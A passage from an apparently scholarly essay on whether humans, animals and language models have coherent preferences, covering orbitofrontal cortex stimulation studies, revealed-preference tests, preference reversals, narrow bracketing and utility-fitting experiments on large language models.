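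If the current had blurred the values themselves, it should have had this effect during either offer. The researchers conclude that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex take part in comparing the values. The monkeys made no more errors than usual, responded no more slowly, and didn't fall back on habits such as always choosing one side. The result also counts against theories in which an animal accepts or rejects each offer in turn, because if they were right, current during the first offer should also have had an effect.

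| Current in microamperes | Shift towards the juice with the wider range | Shift away from the offer on the screen | More erratic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | no | little or none | yes, during the second offer |
| 25 | weak | no | no |
| 50 | yes | yes | no |
| 100 or more | no | yes | yes, during the second offer |

The last column is puzzling because the weakest and strongest currents made choices erratic and the ones in between did not. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory cells, which upsets a balance that the comparison depends on, while moderate currents excite both kinds of cell and preserve the balance. This is unconfirmed, so we don't yet know why moderate currents leave the comparison intact when weaker ones disrupt it. They also accept that other regions may contribute to the comparison.

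### Choosing without computing values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that such experiments have found values. They use "value" to mean a single number for an option, on one scale for all goods, that describes the option itself rather than how it compares with another. They accept that the brain may compute such numbers when it has to, but think that most choices don't require them. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can tell which one meets their present need without knowing what either is worth.

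One of their examples is the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter and colleagues proposed in 2006. A person who follows it compares two gambles one feature at a time, starting with the worst outcomes, and stops at the first clear difference. In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes are $2,400 and nothing, so the person takes the certain sum. In the second choice, the worst outcome is nothing under both options. The chances of getting nothing, 66 and 67 per cent, are too close to matter, so the person compares the best prizes and takes the option with the $2,500 prize. A person following the heuristic therefore makes the familiar switch without computing a value for any gamble.

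Ivo Vlaev and colleagues asked in 2011 whether the brain calculates value. They distinguished theories that say it values each option first from theories that say it only makes comparisons. On the most radical of the comparison theories, a shopper might notice that one jam is cheaper and tastes better but has a worse label, and choose it because it is better in two of the three comparisons, without ever assigning a number to either jam.

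Steven Piantadosi and Hayden argued in 2015 that we often can't tell from a pattern of choices which kind of process produced it, because many models with a utility stage have a counterpart without one that makes the same predictions about choices and similar predictions about brain activity. For example, suppose grape juice beats tea by 3 on flavour, and tea beats grape juice by 1 on amount. A utility model adds these up and favours grape juice by 2. A monkey could instead attend to only one feature, picked at random with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of flavour, and take whichever drink is better in that respect. It would take the grape juice 75 per cent of the time, and a utility model with the right amount of random error would predict the same figure. This monkey never computes a total for either drink, but setting the odds at 3 to 1 still requires weighing a difference in flavour against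 a difference in amount, so part of the common scale remains.

An animal could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts how much reward the current situation will bring, and an actor stores tendencies to act. The tendency to repeat an act grows when the act brings more reward than the critic predicted and shrinks when it brings less. Hayden and Niv describe four acts that yield one, two, three and three drops of juice. After enough learning, the tendencies may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always gets three drops, but the actor's tendencies don't show that the second act is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

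People sometimes choose as if they had learned which option to pick from a pair rather than what each option is worth. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options was better at bringing rewards and which of two others was better at avoiding losses. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to choose the one from the second pair. That option was worth less, but it had been the better choice in its original pair.

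An agent like this resembles the look-up machine whose table an engineer copied from the calculator, because rewards shaped its tendencies but it doesn't use values for the options when it chooses. Hayden and Niv concede that learning may require a common scale for different kinds of reward, so that the critic can add them up. But such a scale needn't make the animal's preferences transitive or consistent.

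### Whether the signal is value

Researchers measure value by choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with value as they measure it. Brain activity that correlates with value may therefore reflect something else, and Hayden and Niv's list of alternatives includes attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement. When there are only a few options, a cell that responds to the identity of a picture may happen to fire most for the best option and least for the worst. The same problem arises when a swarm of bees chooses a new home. Each scout checks only three or four of about twenty features that matter, and does so badly. Its signal to the others correlates with the quality of the site but does not measure the site's overall value.

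They propose two tests. In the first, a monkey sees a new combination of two pictures, each signalling 0.1 millilitres of juice, and the cells should respond as they do to one picture that signals 0.2. This would rule out cells that respond only to particular pictures, but not cells that merely follow the amount of juice, since both displays signal the same total of the same drink. Combining different juices would be more informative. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues came close to this in 2019. Shi reports that they offered monkeys bundles of two juices and found cells that followed the combined value of a bundle. But a monkey that had seen the same bundles many times could have learned each one as a separate item.

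For the second test, researchers would change a preference without changing what the option is worth, for instance by showing a picture of it repeatedly. Hayden and Niv say that the activity of value cells should then stay the same, but that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes. This test seems too strict for utility. If seeing the picture makes a monkey prefer the tea more strongly, the utility of the tea has risen, and a signal of utility should rise too.

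Another objection rests on a 1999 finding by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz. Some cells responded strongly to a middling reward when the alternative was worse, and weakly when the alternative was better. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the cells encode the result of a comparison, which leaves open what was compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, writing ten years before Hayden and Niv, thought that the cells were still encoding values but had adapted to the range of rewards on offer. Signals for values and for comparisons may well exist side by side. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two options in turn and found that many cells encoded the difference in value once the second appeared.

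The 50-microampere experiment answers part of this criticism. If the cells encoded only which juice was on offer, or how alert the monkey was, extra firing should not have biased the monkey's choices toward the juice with the wider range. But the cells might still encode how strongly each offer attracts the monkey in the current session. If that attraction adapted to the range in the same way, the current would produce the same bias, and the experiment would not have shown that the monkey uses the signal's scale for anything else.

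Experiments on satiety are harder to explain by fixed tendencies to act. Researchers teach an animal which choices lead to which foods, let it eat its fill of one food and then test its choices again. Healthy animals choose that food less, though nothing has happened to weaken the tendency to choose it. Removing the orbitofrontal cortex greatly reduces this effect but, as Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report, leaves basic food preferences intact. The natural explanation is that the region helps the animal work out what a food is worth to it now. A defender of learned tendencies could reply that the animal has different tendencies when hungry and when full, but the animal would need to have learned these separately for each food.

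### Values that teach instead of choosing

A value can have effects without taking part in the choice itself. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, trained rats on a task that separates the role of values in learning from their role in choice. A rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One opens the left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and the right one otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The rat then has to visit whichever outcome port has opened. One outcome port gives water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap without warning.

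The rat therefore chooses between the first two ports but learns about the second two. If the left outcome port is currently the good one, the choice port that usually leads to it is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32. The rats' behaviour fitted a model that calculates values in this way. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the values of the outcome ports, but tracked those of the choice ports only weakly. Briefly silencing the region changed the rats' behaviour, and the model reproduced this change only when the researchers disrupted its learning and left its use of values in choice intact. Miller and colleagues conclude that the region supplies expected rewards to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. A value would then affect the rat's later choices by changing what it learns.

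Other experiments on rodents disagree with one another. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off the inner part of the region in rats did not affect their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. Switching off the inner part did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on it, so the inactivation had worked. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that mice chose more erratically when the region was inactivated and, as Ballesta and colleagues recount, fell back on strategies such as repeating the last choice.

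Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, think the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task, which an animal needs for predicting outcomes it has not directly experienced. This would explain why animals can still make some choices without it. It also fits the experiments on satiety, in which the animal has to predict the value of a choice it has not made since it ate. Differences between species may matter too. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that separate groups of cells in rodents encode the amount of food and the delay before it, so the rodent region may not combine them into one value as the monkey's seems to.

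These findings are compatible with the results of stimulation, which show that a region can influence a choice but not whether the choice depends on it. Switching the region off tests for that dependence. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in several other regions, where similar interventions also affect decisions. In 2024 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues reported another in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. Cells there combined the value of juice with the value monkeys put on finding out early how much they would get, and the region influenced the monkeys' decisions. If several regions can guide a choice, losing one of them may change little.

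### From two juices to a set of attitudes

If further experiments confirmed that the cells in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex carry utilities, the monkey's choice of grape juice would have the kind of cause that Davidson and Hempel had in mind. Gul and Pesendorfer would then be wrong to treat the monkey's utilities as only a summary of its choices. But the experiments would show this only for choices among a few drinks, made after long training.

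When Xie and Padoa-Schioppa switched monkeys from one pair of juices to another in 2016, cells that had encoded the value of a juice in the first pair came to encode the value of one in the second. These cells seem to take on the values of whatever is on offer, so they don't keep a permanent record of what apple juice is worth. If so, the brain wouldn't need to store Pollock's enormous list. But the monkey could then give apple juice one value when the alternative is tea and another when it has to decide how long to wait for it. Researchers could test for integration by using a current to raise the value of a juice and checking whether the monkey would also wait longer or work harder for it.

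The stimulation experiments also didn't test credences, because the monkey knew exactly how much juice each offer would bring. Other recordings show that cells in the region respond to the probability of getting juice as well as the amount, but a combined signal doesn't separate the two. Suppose a monkey values a 0.5 chance of two drops as much as one certain drop, and a current raises the value of that chance to 1.2 certain drops. The monkey may now value the two drops as if they were 2.4, or it may think its chance of getting them is 0.6. As with Mira's ticket, one choice can't show which has changed, but a pair of bets could. One bet would pay two drops if a light turns green, and the other would pay two drops if it doesn't. If the current raises the utility of the juice, both bets should become more attractive, but if it raises the monkey's credence in a green light, the first should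 become more attractive and the second less.

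## How coherent human and animal choices turn out to be

The experiments with electric currents were possible because the monkeys chose consistently enough for researchers to estimate an exchange rate between juices. Most evidence about coherence comes from choices alone, and the conclusions depend on which choices researchers compare. They can check whether someone's choices are consistent within one task, whether different tasks reveal the same preferences, or whether the person takes one decision into account when making another at the same time. Steve, who chose seafood on holiday and steak at lunch, would fail a check only if it compared those two choices.

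### Consistent purchases

Suppose a shopper has 10 euros to spend on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 euro and a pear costs 2, and he buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he buys four apples and two pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 8 euros on Monday, leaving him 2 euros for more fruit. Since he didn't buy it then, he seems to prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost only 8 euros on Tuesday, and he bought the other one. If he always wants more fruit, no single ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

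Economists look for such conflicts with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A basket x is revealed preferred to y if the buyer chose x when y cost no more, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y, for example from x to z and from z to y. A buyer violates GARP if x is revealed preferred to y but he buys y when x costs less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits them all. So researchers can test whether a buyer could be maximising such a function without guessing which one.

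Afriat also devised an index of how close a buyer comes to satisfying GARP. We count y as rejected in favour of x only if y would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent on x, and the index is the largest e at which no conflict remains. Each basket the shopper rejected would have cost 8 of his 10 euros, so his index is 0.8. (At exactly 0.8 he counts as indifferent between the baskets, which GARP allows.) In effect, we excuse him for overlooking savings of up to a fifth of his budget.

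Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems of this kind over the internet. The goods were points in a blue account and points in a red one. A computer picked one account with equal probability, and the participant earned only the points in that account. One problem might offer 50 blue points, 100 red points or a mixture, at a rate of two red points for each blue one.

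The average index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues report that 45.2 per cent of participants scored above 0.95, a threshold that some economists use for near-consistency, and that 22.8 per cent never violated GARP. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of simulated participants who chose at random. The simulated participants averaged 0.659. People under 35 averaged 0.920 and people over 64 averaged 0.843. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 on a more demanding version with 50 problems.

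The consistency scores seem to reflect something that matters outside the experiment. In a sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the money went with roughly 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, even among households with similar incomes and education. This is only a correlation, and it was weaker when the researchers used a stricter index of consistency.

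A high score doesn't require much coherence, though. Someone who always put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1. When blue points cost more than red ones, this is a bad policy for anyone who wants more money. In the problem above, 40 blue points and 20 red ones give an even chance of 40 or 20 points, while the same budget could buy 20 blue and 60 red, a better gamble with an even chance of 20 or 60. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and applied the test to all 50 choices. The average index fell to 0.733.

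GARP doesn't test the independence axiom either, so people who switch in Allais's problem could pass. Someone who always put equal numbers of points in both accounts would score 1 by following a rule that needs no utilities, so their choices, like the look-up machine's answers, would be consistent without coming from stored values. Choi and colleagues accept that people may pass because they use a simple rule, in which case the ranking that fits their choices may not be their real one.

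### Cycles and changing rankings

Some people violate transitivity in a predictable way. In 1969 Amos Tversky designed five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to see. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles would tend to ignore the chances and take the bigger prize. Comparing the first gamble with the last, the same person would notice the difference in chances and might take the $4.00 gamble. Tversky picked eight students who had shown signs of this pattern and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of them produced cycles, in which they usually chose each gamble over the next in the series but the last over the first.

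However, people offered the same pair of gambles repeatedly don't always choose the same one. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student chose more than half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that this method can make transitive preferences look cyclic. Suppose someone ranks three options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but this person chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

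They therefore used a different test. Whenever someone prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity requires a preference for A over C, so the chances of choosing each option must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The person with three rankings passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A each 80 per cent of the time would fail, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. When Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and ran a similar experiment, nearly all the choices were compatible with transitive rankings that changed from one occasion to another.

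This is a good defence of transitivity, but it doesn't support the claim that coherence explains how actions fit together over time. Like the Russian nobleman, people whose rankings change between trials are coherent at each moment but have no lasting preferences to connect their choices.

### Monkeys and slime moulds

In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade metal tokens for food. When the researchers made one food cheaper and reduced the monkeys' allowance to compensate, the monkeys bought more of the cheaper food, and their purchases were consistent with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

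The same monkeys were sensitive to how a trade was presented. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and half the time added another. A second experimenter showed it two pieces and half the time took one away. Both offered an even chance of one piece or two, but the monkeys traded with the first experimenter about seven times in ten. An observer could make these choices coherent by counting "one piece, after seeing two" as a separate and worse outcome, as we did with regret in Allais's problem. But a utility function for amounts of food, which was enough to explain their purchases, can't explain this preference.

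In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain. It spreads towards food and away from light, and they offered it foods that differed in quality and lighting. Its choices between pairs of options formed a transitive ranking. However, it chose one option more often when they added a third that was worse, so its choices depended on what else was available and not only on a fixed value for each food.

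A slime mould ranks a few patches of food consistently, but nobody thinks it could rank every prospect or that it has degrees of belief. Transitive choices among a few similar options are therefore weak evidence that the chooser has the preferences and beliefs that decision theory describes.

### Whether different tasks reveal the same preferences

Economists routinely estimate a person's attitude to risk from a few gambles and use it to predict other behaviour, so it is a natural place to look for preferences that carry over from one task to another. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests that yielded 39 measures of their attitude to risk. Participants did tasks such as choosing between gambles or pumping up a simulated balloon that earned them more the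 larger it grew, as long as it didn't burst. They also answered questionnaires about how much they liked risk and reported how often they smoked, drank or gambled.

The task-based measures of risk preference had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the questionnaires, where 0 means that one measure doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants by their average position across the tasks, the result looked almost the same as if each task had ranked them at random. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) likewise found in *The risk elicitation puzzle* that people's measured preference for risk changed considerably with the method of measurement.

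The questionnaires agreed better, with an average correlation of 0.20, and Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from them that was related to real habits such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a correlation of 0.85 between people's scores on this factor six months apart. So people seem to have a lasting disposition towards risk, but the choices economists use to measure utility reveal very little of it.

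One explanation is that the tasks are noisy. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of the tasks at 0.25, so about three quarters of the differences between people's scores were random error. Questionnaires about attitudes to risk had a reliability of 0.61.

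Because of random error, even two measures of exactly the same trait should correlate no more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two typical tasks, this limit is √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 between tasks, so random error could account for most of the disagreement. For a task and a questionnaire, the limit is √(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.39, but the average correlation was only around 0.1 or lower, so they must be measuring partly different things. These calculations are rough because they use averages over very different measures. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed, which suggests that random error is not the main problem.

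Weak correlations between measures of risk-taking are compatible with everyone satisfying the axioms. A coherent person can love skydiving and hate losing money, because the axioms allow different attitudes to risk for different goods. Choices in the balloon task also depend on when the participant expects the balloon to burst, so they reflect credences as well as utilities. But if a utility function estimated from one set of gambles barely predicts how a person will act in the balloon task, it can't do much to explain how that person's actions fit together.

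### One pair of gambles, two questions

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about the same pair of gambles in two ways. One gamble offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first when asked to pick between them, but named a higher price for the second when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble.

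Suppose someone chooses the safer of two gambles but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If the prices are sincere, she finds the safer gamble as good as $3.50 and the riskier one as good as $5. Since she prefers $5 to $3.50, transitivity implies that she should prefer the riskier gamble, but she chose the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit experiments that had found this pattern, but they found it again in 1979 after trying to rule out every explanation they could think of. A common psychological explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price than when they choose. If that is right, an observer who asked only for choices and an observer who asked only for prices would attribute different rankings to the same person, and neither ranking would determine all her decisions.

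Slovic and others concluded that people often construct preferences when asked for them instead of recalling ones they already have. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 how constructed preferences could still look orderly. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay that price for each of several products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest numbers offered about $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one.

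In another experiment by Ariely and his colleagues, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The researchers called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". People adjust later answers to fit their first one, so their valuations become consistent with one another whatever number they started from.

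The size of this effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects of arbitrary numbers in 2012, so we shouldn't assume that a random number can triple what people will pay for anything. But even a modest effect would make it harder to infer from people's orderly valuations that they have stored utilities. If a student's offer for the keyboard depends on the digits of an identity number, the utility she had before the experiment can't have determined the offer. Her valuations would fit together because she remembered her first answer and compared the products sensibly.

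### Decisions made together

So far the participants have faced one decision at a time. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two decisions and told them to consider both before choosing. In the first decision, they could have

- A: $240 for certain, or
- B: a 25 per cent chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

In the second, they could

- C: lose $750 for certain, or
- D: have a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise lose nothing.

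Most people like the certain gain in A and dislike the certain loss in C, and 73 per cent chose A and D. Only 3 per cent chose B and C, although that pair is better than A and D whichever way the gamble turns out.

| | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) repeated this experiment with real money and found that 28 per cent of participants chose the worse combination. The proportion was higher in a representative survey that used large hypothetical sums. When participants chose directly among the four combinations, nobody in the laboratory chose the worse one, and far fewer people in the survey did. The paper estimated that about 83 per cent of the people surveyed bracketed narrowly, meaning that they made each decision without regard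 to the other.

These people can make this mistake even with an ordinary utility function. Suppose Nadia values a gain by its square root and a loss by minus the square root of its size. If she considers each decision separately, A is worth √240, or about 15.5, and B is worth 0.25 × √1,000, or about 7.9, so she takes A. C is worth about −27.4 and D about −23.7, so she takes D. If she applied the same function to her total gain or loss, A and D together would be worth about −16.8, and B and C together about −16.6, so she would choose B and C. She makes the wrong choice because she applies the function to each decision separately instead of to the total.

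Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that this problem is almost unavoidable for people who bracket narrowly. Each of them will choose a worse combination in some simple pair of independent decisions, unless their willingness to take a given gamble never depends on how much money they already have. The exception includes people with a utility function of the form −e^(−kx), where k measures how much they dislike risk. For two independent gambles with payments X and Y, the expected utility of the total is then

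E[−e^(−k(X + Y))] = −E[e^(−kX)] × E[e^(−kY)]

The best choice of X is therefore the same whatever Y is, so deciding separately does no harm. But many people seem to become more willing to gamble as they get richer, and for them deciding separately can do harm.

Camara's theorems suggest why an agent with limited time might bracket narrowly, but two decisions with only four combinations aren't hard to compute. The people who chose A and D could easily have found the better combination, as they did when Rabin and Weizsäcker showed them the totals. This suggests that they didn't see there was a combination to consider. Narrow bracketing is therefore more damaging than an occasional slip to the explanation by coherence, which requires integrated attitudes, because most people in these experiments didn't consider the two decisions together.

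### The dispute over complexity

If departures from the axioms are mistakes, people might still have coherent preferences that they fail to act on. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to find out whether the departures are mistakes by removing the risk from gambles while leaving them just as hard to evaluate.

Participants saw a set of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In one condition, an ordinary lottery, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other, which Oprea calls the lottery's mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes for certain. If 10 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of $25, while the mirror pays $2.50. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and 12 mirrors by choosing between each of them and a list of alternatives.

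Participants' choices among the lotteries departed from expected utility theory in familiar ways. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. They also turned down gambles in which the possible gain was somewhat larger than an equally likely loss. Economists usually attribute such choices to tastes for risk, for example that people dislike losses more than they like gains.

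But the participants treated the mirrors in much the same way. For example, if 50 boxes each contain $12 and 50 each cost $10, the mirror pays half of $12 minus half of $10, which is $1 for certain. Anyone who prefers to receive nothing gives up a dollar, and a dislike of losses can't justify that choice because there is no chance of a loss. People who showed these patterns strongly with lotteries also tended to show them strongly with mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour that economists attribute to tastes for risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. He reports similar results when he made the arithmetic easier and when he tested university students with more training and higher pay.

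Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed the data and think the experiment mostly measured confusion. They found that 75 per cent of participants made errors on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. These participants chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies, and their choices accounted for the similarity between lotteries and mirrors. In a post on Data Colada, a research methods blog, Simonsohn suggests that the experiment confused them.

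Confusion alone could make people appear to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones when nobody does. Suppose a third of participants picked values at random between $0 and $25, while the others valued every mirror correctly. The average value given to a mirror worth $2.50 would be about $5.83, because random answers can be too high by much more than they can be too low. The average for a mirror worth $22.50 would be about $19.17, for the opposite reason. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors wouldn't rule this out, since people who answered at random in one condition would probably do so in the other.

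Defenders of the experiment object that errors on training questions are a poor measure of whether someone misunderstood the payments. Oprea replies that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made, and that he is arguing that complexity influences how people value lotteries. That more limited claim seems likely. Establishing the stronger claim, that complexity accounts for most of the familiar patterns, would require an experiment in which nearly everyone clearly understands what the mirrors pay.

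The view that coherent preferences produce people's choices between gambles would fail under either result. If Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues are right, the patterns in these choices may well reflect real tastes for risk that don't fit expected utility theory. If Oprea is right, many people may have coherent preferences, but their choices come from shortcuts that distort those preferences whenever an option is hard to evaluate. An explanation of a choice would then have to include the shortcut as well as the preferences.

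### Whether people want to obey the axioms

Savage at first made the same choices in Allais's problem that many people make. He then rewrote the options as numbered tickets, saw that his two choices conflicted, and decided that one of them had been a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would react this way. They showed students an argument for the independence axiom and an argument against it, and most of the students who had violated the axiom still did. Many researchers took this as a sign that the violations reflected people's considered preferences.

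In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully. The participants then chose between lotteries. If a choice conflicted with an axiom the participant had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed this out and let the participant reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were related to response times and measures of thinking skills.

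Asking people to endorse an axiom before they reconsider choices that conflict with it may encourage them to side with the axiom. An abstract rule such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C" sounds reasonable until people see a case where it is inconvenient, and they may dislike contradicting something they have just endorsed. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both this method and a rival one that confronts participants more directly as involving a kind of "education" or "preaching". But participants could have given up the axiom instead, so their decision to change the choice is some evidence that they regarded the choice as the mistake.

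If it was a mistake, the participants' concern for consistency did affect what they chose, which is awkward for Kolodny's view. But their original choices conflicted, so this doesn't show that coherent preferences had produced them. The experimenters also did the hardest part for the participants by finding two relevant facts and putting them side by side. Someone who buys insurance in March and a lottery ticket in October will rarely have anyone to do this, and may never compare the two decisions.

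## Whether language models have preferences that guide what they do

The people in Ariely's experiments could make their valuations consistent by remembering their first answer. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally can't do this, because each conversation starts without a record of the others. Developers train an LLM first to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text, and then to follow instructions. Researchers can give the model thousands of separate choices, test whether a single ranking fits them, and then test whether that ranking predicts anything else the model does.

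### Fitting utilities to thousands of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 18 models that anyone can download and 5 proprietary ones, all from early 2025 or earlier.

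Models often favour one answer letter regardless of which outcome it labels, so the researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" then seems to choose each outcome half the time, as if it were indifferent between them.

To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

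P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the function that Shi used for the monkeys' choices. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, a houseplant has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If the parrot's mean were 2, the figure would be about 98 per cent. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the answers.

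If a language model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of mean utilities can reproduce all three preferences. Researchers therefore fit the utilities to some of the model's choices and check how often it picks the outcome with the higher mean utility in the rest. High accuracy shows that one ranking describes most of the language model's choices but, as with the tests on shoppers' purchases, not that the ranking produced them.

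### Larger models and more orderly rankings

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. If a coin toss decided each comparison among three outcomes, the preferences would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

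The researchers then offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They treated each lottery as one more outcome, estimated its utility from the model's choices, and compared this with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their odds. The lottery's utility was closer to this average in larger models. This also held when the model had to supply the odds itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning. These results are more impressive than the low rate of cycles, because the fitting method infers the size of a utility difference from how reliably the model chooses, and this does not force a lottery's utility to match the average for its prizes.

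The researchers trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers that make up a model's internal activity. A probe predicted the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activity produced by that outcome's description alone. In larger models, the probe's predictions accounted for the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. As with the recordings from monkeys' brain cells, this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose. Descriptions of a famine and a holiday differ in many ways that correlate with how desirable people find them, and a program trained on human writing would probably represent those differences even if it had no preferences.

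Training a model to choose differently partly tests whether preferences cause its choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political choices also changed in scenarios outside the training. Changing some entries in a look-up table would leave the others as they were, so the model's choices must share some causes. These could be utilities or a general rule about which policies to favour.

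Some of the fitted values were alarming. The researchers estimated how the utility of saving N people from a country grew with N, then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked directly. It isn't obvious which answers express its values, since both are replies to questions about what it prefers.

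The researchers also asked questions without listing the options, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. As in the multiple-choice questions, the models were only saying what they would choose.

### Order, wording and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. All twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and most of them rarely produced cycles. The table gives five models' scores, with 1 being perfect.

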